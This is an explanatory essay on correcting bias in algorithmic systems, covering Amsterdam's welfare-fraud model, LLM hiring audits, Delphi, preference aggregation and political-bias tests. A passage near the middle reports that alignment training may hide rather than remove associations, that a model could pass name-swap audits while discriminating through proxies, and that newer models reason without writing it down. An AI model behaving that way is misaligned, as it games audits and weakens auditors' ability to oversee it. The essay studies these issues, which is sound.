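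Amsterdam began work on a model called Smart Check in 2019, the year the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amsterdam's caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find a larger share of real errors.

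Its developers chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The developers trained the model on data from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare, and the city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

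Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Of everyone, those flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Of everyone, those wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those with nothing to investigate, those flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those flagged, those wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure and on other applicants by the other three. The city decided to equalise the second measure, the share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

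The city first ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also examined its caseworkers, which few institutions do before they switch to software. The caseworkers had the opposite tendencies, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

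The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among cases that didn't, they did the reverse. On the old applications, this nearly eliminated the difference in wrongful flags by nationality, but the gap in the last measure in the table grew substantially. The model already wrongly flagged parents caring for children full time more often than other people, and the reweighting also widened this gap, which the city had not tested for.

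In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications with errors. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

The model probably flagged too many applications because over half of its training cases deserved investigation, a far higher share than in the pilot. A higher cut-off would have reduced the flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it may be chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of the men, a 22% difference between the sexes would appear about 8% of the time in a pilot of this size even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex. The pilot is good evidence that the correction had not been shown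 to work on new applicants, but weaker evidence that the model had acquired a lasting bias against women.

The project's main opponent was the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. Its comments persuaded them to use fewer facts about applicants and to drop age, but after six months the council stopped taking part. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Reweighting could not have answered that objection, which would apply even to a model with equal error rates. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the existing process also discriminated and said the council had always held that view. She and other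 advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of recipients.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing nationalities could still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off. He also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

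The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted perhaps 12 more months of testing. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the project. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, on a system it had hoped would save €2.4 million a year. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping was also a decision, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whose biases the city had measured but not corrected. He was right about that, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on those biases. But the pilot gave no reason to think the model would have treated applicants better.

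### Correcting a system bought from a vendor

Amsterdam could reweight its data because it built the model itself. Many public bodies buy a finished system under a contract that lets them see the scores but not change the model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what such a buyer can do about bias. They studied an Ontario college that uses software to predict which new students won't complete their programmes, so that advisers can offer help. The researchers couldn't experiment on that system, so they trained a similar model on the college's records of 168,550 students. They then applied six published correction methods without looking inside the model or retraining it.

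Before any of these corrections, the model flagged 24% of domestic students and 8% of international students. It missed 44% of the domestic students who were later unsuccessful and 56% of the international ones.

One method set a separate cut-off for each group so that the model flagged about half the students in each. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would then have 100 flagged students. That number is high largely because the researchers chose a 50% target. A 15% target would have given each adviser 30 students, but it would still not have reflected real differences in how many students in each group need help.

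A second method made successful women and successful men about equally likely to be flagged needlessly. It did this by flagging very few people, so the share of struggling women whom the model missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%. Another method changed only 23 of 42,138 predictions when the researchers used it to correct for age, and none when they used it for gender or residency.

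As the researchers had programmed them, two of the methods treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. They therefore gave international students more predictions of success, although these students already received more than domestic students did. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students the model missed rose from 56% to 77%. When the researchers set the other method to favour whichever group had fewer predictions of success, the gap between domestic and international students fell from 16 percentage points to 9, but the model then missed 50% of struggling domestic students, up from 44%.

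McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases where the figures on an institution's dashboard converge while the errors that affect people stay the same or get worse. They studied one college and a stand-in model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the confusion over international students is likely to recur, because these methods are designed to give a disadvantaged group more "favourable" predictions. A favourable prediction from a bank's model leads to a loan, but at this college a prediction of success means no adviser gets in touch. A college that doesn't specify in the method whether a flag is a help or a burden may correct in the wrong direction.

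### Hiring by language model

An employer that screens applicants with a commercial language model is in a similar position. It can change the model's instructions, but only the developer can change the training. Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 models for *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) while a lawsuit against the screening company Workday moved forward in an American court.

The study used 6,007 entry-level American job postings and pairs of fictional applicants with the same education, work history, age and sex. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each model was instructed to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether an applicant should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 complete pairs.

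GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave a yes to applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than to those with Black-sounding names. Only the applicant with the white-sounding name got a yes in 953 pairs, compared with 443 pairs in which only the other applicant did. In all 13 later models, the gap either favoured Black-sounding names, by at most 3.01 points, or was too small to distinguish from zero. A parallel test of 13 models with men's and women's names showed much the same pattern, and the table shows six of them. Its last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

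| Model | Advantage for white-sounding names (points) | Advantage for men's names (points) | Pairs in which the two racial names got different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | −0.35, not significant | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14, not significant | +0.11, not significant | 7.4% |
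| GLM-5.1 (2026) | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini has almost no average gap because changing the name shifted its answers in both directions about equally often, but its answer changed in a larger share of pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo's did. Some of this may be sensitivity to any change of wording rather than to race. Still, a small average gap doesn't help an applicant who loses an interview because of her name, even if white applicants lose interviews because of theirs.

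The gaps are also hard to compare because the models accept very different shares of applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91%, so a gap of about 2 points means that it rejected applicants with Black-sounding names about a quarter more often than those with white-sounding names (roughly 10% versus 8%).

The audit used a single prompt and changed only the names in it. It switched off the newest OpenAI model's step-by-step reasoning, which an employer might leave on. Only one model dates from 2023, so the claim that models changed direction after that year has a baseline of one model. The finding about the later models is much stronger, since they come from eight developers and none significantly favours white-sounding names.

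### Other questions, other gaps

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested GPT-4 and other models from the same period or earlier. The models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them offered women less money. The average difference was under 3 cents on the dollar. Telling the models to be fair or to explain their answers didn't consistently reduce the bias, and asking for explanations made them noticeably less likely to hire anyone.

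*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pay gap in five models, some of them more recent. The researchers made a male and a female version of each of 2,484 résumés for six racial or ethnic groups. Every model's average salary estimate was 1 to 3% higher for the male versions. But besides changing names and pronouns, the researchers had described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". When they kept these words the same in a smaller test on four models, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimates of three models when the models acted as ordinary recruiters, but of only one when they acted as senior experts. Much of the gap therefore came from wording that stood in for sex. Differences by race were less consistent.

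The wording of a job advertisement can also affect a model's recommendations. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave six small models pairs of advertisements with the same job title. The models recommended an advertisement less strongly to non-white candidates when it used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" than when it stressed equal opportunity. The models were given each candidate's race as an explicit label, which few real applications contain. But Gao and colleagues' audit couldn't have detected this effect, because they gave their models only the firm, title, place and date of each posting.

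Keita and colleagues describe two other audits that found gaps in opposite directions. In 2025, Karvonen and Marks added realistic details to the hiring task and found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, which simple instructions against bias failed to prevent. In the other audit, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher marks to women but lower marks to Black men. Even if a model shows no bias in one test, an employer can't infer that it will be even-handed about pay, with fuller résumés or for Black men in particular. The employer has to test the decision it plans to make, with its own advertisements and instructions.

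### Whether post-training removes associations or hides them

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed a preference for white-sounding names and later brought some models close to neutral. The timing fits that explanation, but they didn't compare any model before and after its post-training, so changes in the original training text may also have contributed. If post-training is the cause, it may have removed the old associations or only taught the models not to show them in familiar situations.

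Evidence from older models favours the second possibility. According to Keita and colleagues, Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that language models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. Instructions to be fair hid the bias only on the surface. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 showed no bias on three standard tests but did show bias on tests adapted from psychologists' measures of implicit bias, which ask about associations indirectly. They stress that their results are not evidence about whether a model has anything like a human mind.

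These models are now old, but *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a 2026 medical study, found stereotyped word associations in somewhat newer ones. Their average score was 0.38 on a scale where zero means no bias. DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.47 and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22, so greater capability didn't remove the associations.

An association doesn't always lead to a biased decision. A model has to learn which stereotypes exist to interpret a novel or recognise an insult, and it could learn them all and still rate two résumés equally. For an applicant, it matters whether the association affects decisions in situations the developer didn't train for.

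Research on other kinds of bad behaviour gives some reason to worry that corrections may not carry over to new situations. Anthropic reported in 2026 that training a model on cases close to a test improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Other methods carried over much better, including teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others. Lindsey wrote of work at the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training, the part of post-training meant to give a model good values, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's models often changed their behaviour only in narrow contexts.

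Neither source is about hiring, so they can't show that the same thing happened to preferences about names. But developers know that auditors swap names on résumés, and a model could learn to treat names evenly while still treating applicants differently because of a dialect, a club or a women's college. Auditors can look for this by changing clues that developers are less likely to have trained on. Reading a model's written explanation is a weaker check. Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which is one reason the team is developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

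### What the correction is for

Correcting a system requires a target, and people who disagree about the target will judge the same change differently. For example, they might disagree about whether a model has improved if it used to favour white-sounding names by 2 points and now favours Black-sounding names by 2.

Gao and colleagues regard both gaps as failures of equal treatment. Someone who thinks equally qualified people should have the same chance will agree, because the applicants differ only in name. If this person wants a gap of zero, the developer corrected too far and should reduce the correction. A rejected white applicant, though, may find "overcorrection" too mild a word for a new form of discrimination.

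Someone who follows Hellman or Eidelson may see a model's preference for Black applicants as a possible remedy. The field experiment on which Gao and colleagues based their method found that large American employers favoured white-sounding names by 1.6 points. If half of all employers kept that preference and the other half used a model that favoured Black-sounding names equally strongly, applicants of both races would have the same chance on average. However, Hellman's argument is about people whose qualifications suffered from injustice, and in these tests the qualifications are identical. Eidelson's argument fits better, because more interviews for Black applicants could help to break a lasting pattern of disadvantage. On his view, the size of the preference should depend on how much good it does, which nobody has measured.

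On Muralidharan and colleagues' view, critics may publicly demand that a developer remove the old preference for white-sounding names, just as they may demand that a lender stop treating equal risks differently by race. Whether they may also demand removal of the reversed preference depends on whether any reasonable theory of justice permits it as compensation, which people already dispute in arguments over affirmative action. Someone who opposes screening by software would object to the model whichever group it favored.

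Even people who support compensation have reason to object to how this compensation came about. The gap ranges from zero to 3 points depending on which model an employer buys, and it is sometimes larger for women than for Black applicants and sometimes smaller. There is no sign that any developer chose these amounts. Amsterdam at least named the inequality it wanted to remove, so its officials could tell that they had failed to remove it.

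## Whether a system can learn disputed values from people's judgments

When people disagree about what a correction should aim for, a developer can ask many of them what they think is right and train a system on their answers. Even then, the developer's choices about whom to ask and how to combine conflicting answers affect what the system learns.

### Delphi

Researchers in Seattle trained a language model, Delphi, on people's moral judgments so that it could read a description of a situation and return a short verdict. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the first paper on Delphi, describes 1.7 million training examples that the team drew from existing collections of everyday situations. The judgments came from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues,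 2025), reports that these workers were mostly educated, white and American. Delphi's verdict is "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

The method follows Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments about particular cases and look for the pattern behind them. Jiang and colleagues preferred it to a list of rules partly because it leaves less room for the researchers' own values. Rawls later decided that such judgments weren't enough, since people may share a prejudice. He wanted to check them against principles of justice and use each to revise the other.

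In a test on 1,000 new cases, Delphi's answers matched crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Three workers rated each answer, and the majority rating counted. An answer that only 70% of workers would accept wins a majority of three 78% of the time, so a system can score high even when many workers disagree with its answers. The score measures agreement with the kind of people who supplied the training judgments.

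To look for bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, but 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people. When the researchers changed the wording to say that people *should* have the right, the overall rejection rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original rejections may therefore reflect how society treats poor people more than a view about what they deserve. With the original wording, extra training on questions that Delphi had answered badly cut the overall rate from 1.3% to 0.7%.

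Delphi also labeled eating with the left hand in India and Sri Lanka as normal, though many people there find it offensive. According to the Carnegie Council, visitors to Delphi's public website soon obtained racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and the site added a disclaimer within days. Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable but $15 billion as wasteful.

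Jiang and colleagues conclude that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday ethical decisions. They want future systems to draw on a much wider range of people. Doing so should fix the mistake about left hands, because what Indian diners find offensive is a matter of fact. It would not settle a question on which Indians and Americans have different moral views, and somebody would still have to decide how much each country's answers count.

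### From description to prescription

Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi describes people's judgments without endorsing them. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, reply that a system can't issue moral verdicts and remain purely descriptive. Whatever its makers intended, a system that outputs "It's wrong" tells the reader what not to do, instead of reporting that "most of the workers we asked think this is wrong."

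Talat and colleagues call the underlying problem the "tyranny of the mean". When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, their average guess was very close, and anyone could check it by weighing the ox. An average moral judgment can't be checked by measurement, and it tends to reflect whatever most people currently accept. Prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe and has majority support in some areas, so a model trained on judgments from those places could reproduce that prejudice in its moral judgments. Societies have abandoned such views through argument, but people can't argue with Delphi or hold anyone responsible for its judgments, since the crowdworkers never saw the cases it now evaluates.

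The complaint about the form of the answer is convincing, and developers could partly address it by reporting who agreed and how many. The complaint about averages is weaker where nearly everyone agrees, and Jiang and colleagues point to research that finds important similarities between societies' moral systems. Still, near-unanimous opinion has supported slavery. Today's chatbots can give reasons and respond to objections, which Delphi couldn't, but winning an argument with one doesn't usually change what it tells other users.

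### How training combines people who disagree

Chatbots usually learn from comparisons instead of verdicts. During post-training, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer *a* a score *u*(*a*), and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers *a* to *b* is

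e<sup>*u*(*a*)</sup> / (e<sup>*u*(*a*)</sup> + e<sup>*u*(*b*)</sup>)

There is one score per answer, not one per rater, so the formula treats disagreement between raters as noise.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this procedure ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer gets a point each time a rater prefers it to another answer. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with seven points to A's six, although three of the five raters prefer A.

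| | Raters who prefer it to A | To B | To C | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | | 2 |

A beats each rival by three votes to two, but B wins the count. B also gets the highest score, because the procedure adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted share of wins against all its rivals equals its actual share. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the order of the scores has to match the order of the points. The fitted scores imply that 42% of raters prefer A to B, although 60% do.

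Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same example with colours and point out that A would have won without C. Whoever chooses which answers the raters compare can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's opinion of A or B. The raters can also manipulate the result. If two of A's three supporters pretend to like B least, A wins by 6 points to 5.

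B is a defensible winner because nobody ranks it last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) observes that the Borda count favours options that many people accept as a second choice over options that a majority strongly prefers. A person who values compromise may welcome that in moral advice, while someone in the majority may find the advice bland.

The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers comes up equally often and, according to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), a reward model that can give any answer any score. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), preference training does respect majorities if only one rater judges each comparison, though the majority on each pair is then a single person. The same paper also cites a proof that as the pool of raters grows, majority preferences become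 almost certain to form a circle, as they did with the three voting blocs. That can't hold in every setting, because if people rank three answers at random, the chance of a circle never rises above about 9%, however many people vote. The chance is much higher when there are many possible answers, and a chatbot can give a huge number.

### Votes that ignore how much people care

A would win under majority rule, but Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case in which following the majority is the problem. A company's chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% each gain 50. Including the information is worth 9.2 points per user on average, but users vote four to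 one against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison shows which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. Developers could ask raters how strong each preference is, but raters could exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

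Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with a "maximal lottery". This rule gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat it, on average, in majority votes. An answer that beats all its rivals gets a probability of 1. If there are three answers, and the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each gets a third. The rule stops irrelevant options from changing the result the way C did, but it would still leave out the Pell Grant.

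Developers who combine people's judgments have to give up some desirable condition, as they do with the fairness measures, and better mathematics can't remove that choice. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. It also uses Amartya Sen's theorem that if a rule accepts every possible set of preferences and never overrides a unanimous preference, it can protect at most one person's right to decide a private matter.

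### Whose views the models reflect

Several researchers have tried to find out whose values trained models express. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) tested language models of the time on 1,498 questions from Pew opinion surveys. One model trained on human feedback expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden. No large group of Americans is that unanimous, so the model had exaggerated the dominant view, much as the captioning system did with women cooks.

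Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models' advice with people's in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the moral dilemmas, the models were more likely than the human participants to favour doing nothing, even when acting would have helped more people. Unlike the participants, they also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. Such a model may advise a user against reporting a colleague's misconduct, and then advise against keeping quiet if the user asks about that instead. Both tendencies also appeared in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit.

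To find the cause, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version with only pretraining showed neither bias, while the version tuned as a chatbot showed both strongly. This suggests that training on what people consider good chatbot behaviour produced the bad advice, though the evidence comes from one family of models, and all the models date from 2024. 404 Media quotes the paper's warning that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

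Nobody's values require an adviser to contradict itself when a user rewords the question, but the other fault, a preference for inaction, has serious defenders, who think causing harm is worse than allowing it. That defence covers only part of the models' behaviour, because they preferred inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

More recently, Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials of ethical dilemmas involving traits such as race and sex. All nine favoured some groups over others, and the models that anyone can download leaned more strongly towards marginalised groups. Results like these need careful checking, because Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral choices. They conclude that some earlier findings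 about models' moral judgments don't stand. A model whose answer changes with the label probably has no stable view on the question.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

A developer can record disagreement among raters instead of averaging it away. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores, which is wide when raters probably disagree. They used a set of comparisons in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help. An ordinary reward model trained on all the comparisons preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A model that judged each answer by the bottom of its range did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 2 percentage points.

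This kind of caution makes sense when some raters are judging danger. But on a disputed moral question, it would let a few people's strong objections remove an answer that most people want.

Work on showing or preserving differences in values is called pluralistic alignment. Taylor Sorensen, who also worked on Delphi, and colleagues distinguish three forms of it. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt whichever viewpoint the user asks for, or give each answer as often as a particular population would. The table applies these ideas and the two voting rules to the five raters in the earlier example.

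| Method | What the model answers | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | B | The three raters who prefer A |
| Maximal lottery | A | The two raters who like A least |
| Matching the population | A 60% of the time and B 40% | A user who gets different advice from a friend by luck |
| Following the user's viewpoint | A or B, depending on the user | Other people whom the user's decision affects |
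| Presenting the range | A and B, with reasons for each | Anyone who thinks one of them is unreasonable, or who needs a single decision |

Presenting the range of views suits a chatbot that helps someone think, since the user makes the choice. It is less useful to a bank or court, which has to act on one answer. It also requires a judgment about which views are reasonable enough to include, and defenders of public justification disagree about that. Many people would be satisfied with a model that explained both sides of assisted dying, but few would want it to do the same for slavery. For issues between those two, the developer has to decide which views to include and can't settle it by counting raters' votes, because a view can be popular without being reasonable.

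### Principles written by the public or by a company

Written principles let outsiders read what a developer is aiming for. When members of the public help write them, as in Collective Constitutional AI, the organisers still decide whom to invite, how to merge similar suggestions and how much support a principle needs. If they keep only the principles that every major group supports, they will leave out the questions people disagree about most, and the model will learn its answers to those from the rest of its training. If a bare majority is enough, the model will follow some principles that the minority rejects.

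Companies also write principles themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has used since early 2024 to train the model, rewarding answers that fit them. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as either conservative or liberal. Another is believing that it isn't the model's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. Many people would want that restraint from a company's product, but it isn't neutral about what good advice is, since a teacher or a priest may think that challenging people is part of caring about them.

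An advantage of Anthropic's approach is that critics can quote the trait they object to, which they can't do with a reward model because its preferences aren't written out in sentences. But publishing the traits doesn't give critics a say in them. Anthropic chose the topics on which the model should hold back its opinion, such as abortion and gun control, and businesses that build on the model can set different standards.

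### Measuring political even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. Fortune (2025) links Anthropic's announcement to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, worded in ways that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model marks answers down for dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, or refusing without good reason. OpenAI based this standard on its own written rules for how its models should behave.

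OpenAI scores political bias in its models' responses from 0 to 1, with lower being better. It reports worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107 for two older models, and about 30% less bias for GPT-5. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations aren't about politics. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones.

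Anthropic's test pairs requests for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and checks whether the two answers are equally thorough and well supported. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97%, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Newer models have since replaced most of these. A 2026 Anthropic system card, which reports the company's tests of a new model, includes a section on political bias and even-handedness.

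Anthropic's main measure will matter more to someone who wants a chatbot to help opposing campaigners equally. A model can do well on it by being equally one-sided for whoever asks. Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in only 46% of its answers. OpenAI's test, which penalises one-sided answers unless the user asked for one, will matter more to someone who wants a chatbot to inform undecided voters.

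Both tests use a language model as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. This consistency doesn't show that the models are right, since they may share a narrower idea of fairness than people do. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, when the two models disagreed, GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. In these tests, the grader's instructions determine whether a polite evasion counts as fair to the person who receives it, which is a moral question.

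Equal treatment also conflicts with accuracy when the evidence favours one side. Anthropic asks its models to stay factually accurate and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. That is sensible, but somebody has to decide when a consensus exists, and people who reject it will consider the decision political. The choice of pairs matters too, because Anthropic's test deals mainly with American politics. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans alike and still neglect a position that is mainstream in Sweden or India. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. It has published its questions and grading instructions, so critics elsewhere can add the positions it left out and run the test again.

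## What the law requires and how it is disputed

An employer that screens applicants also has to obey the law, while OpenAI and Anthropic can choose their own tests of fairness. American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group more than others, without sufficient justification. European law makes much the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

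### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

The program at St George's penalised non-European names, which is unequal treatment. The leading case on unequal effect is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

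Suppose an employer's system never sees race and selects 300 of 1,000 white applicants for interview but only 180 of 1,000 Black applicants. If nobody chose the system in order to exclude Black applicants, it satisfies the rule against unequal treatment. But the Black selection rate is 60% of the white rate, and federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat anything below 80% as evidence of an adverse effect. A lawsuit over that effect has three steps:

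1. The applicants show that the system causes the gap.
2. The employer shows that the system is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap.

A system trained on the opinions of prejudiced managers might fail at the second step. A system that accurately predicts who will do the job well would probably pass, even if unequal schooling explains the gap between groups.

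### When the correction is unequal treatment

The employer could close the gap by lowering the cut-off for Black applicants until 300 of them pass, but it would then treat people with the same score differently because of race. In 1991, Congress prohibited employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

Even a correction that applies to everyone can be unlawful. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a lawsuit over the disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was unequal treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. The Court added that employers may consider how to give everyone a fair opportunity while designing a test. An employer therefore faces less legal risk if it compares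 several models before it screens anyone than if it changes the results afterwards.

### The change in federal policy

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The executive order can change what these agencies enforce, but it can't repeal a statute.

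On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department went further in a formal opinion requested by the EEOC's chair. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the commission's guidelines are unconstitutional. According to the opinion, nearly every job requirement has an unequal effect on some group, and an employer that risks a lawsuit over each one can protect itself most easily by balancing its workforce by race. Because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the opinion argues, the government may not push employers to do so either.

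The opinion interprets Title VII as using unequal effects only to expose practices that probably involve intentional discrimination, but doesn't declare the statute invalid. This interpretation makes each step of a lawsuit harder for applicants. They must show that the practice, rather than outside factors, caused the unequal effect. The employer then has to show only that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and similar procedures count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise. Any alternative practice must work just as well, with no extra cost or burden.

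On this reading, the employer in the example would probably win at the second step just by showing that its system plausibly helps to find good workers. Employers that use learned systems are less secure at the last step, because equally accurate models can affect groups quite differently. Applicants with access to the data might find an equally accurate model with less disparity more easily than they could find a substitute for a written exam.

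But under the opinion, an employer that finds such a model could be accused of intentional discrimination whether it switches or not. Refusing an equally good alternative can be evidence of intentional discrimination. The opinion also holds that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance, so an employer that switches models to shrink the gap could be accused as well. It could avoid this problem if it had another reason to prefer the second model, such as lower cost.

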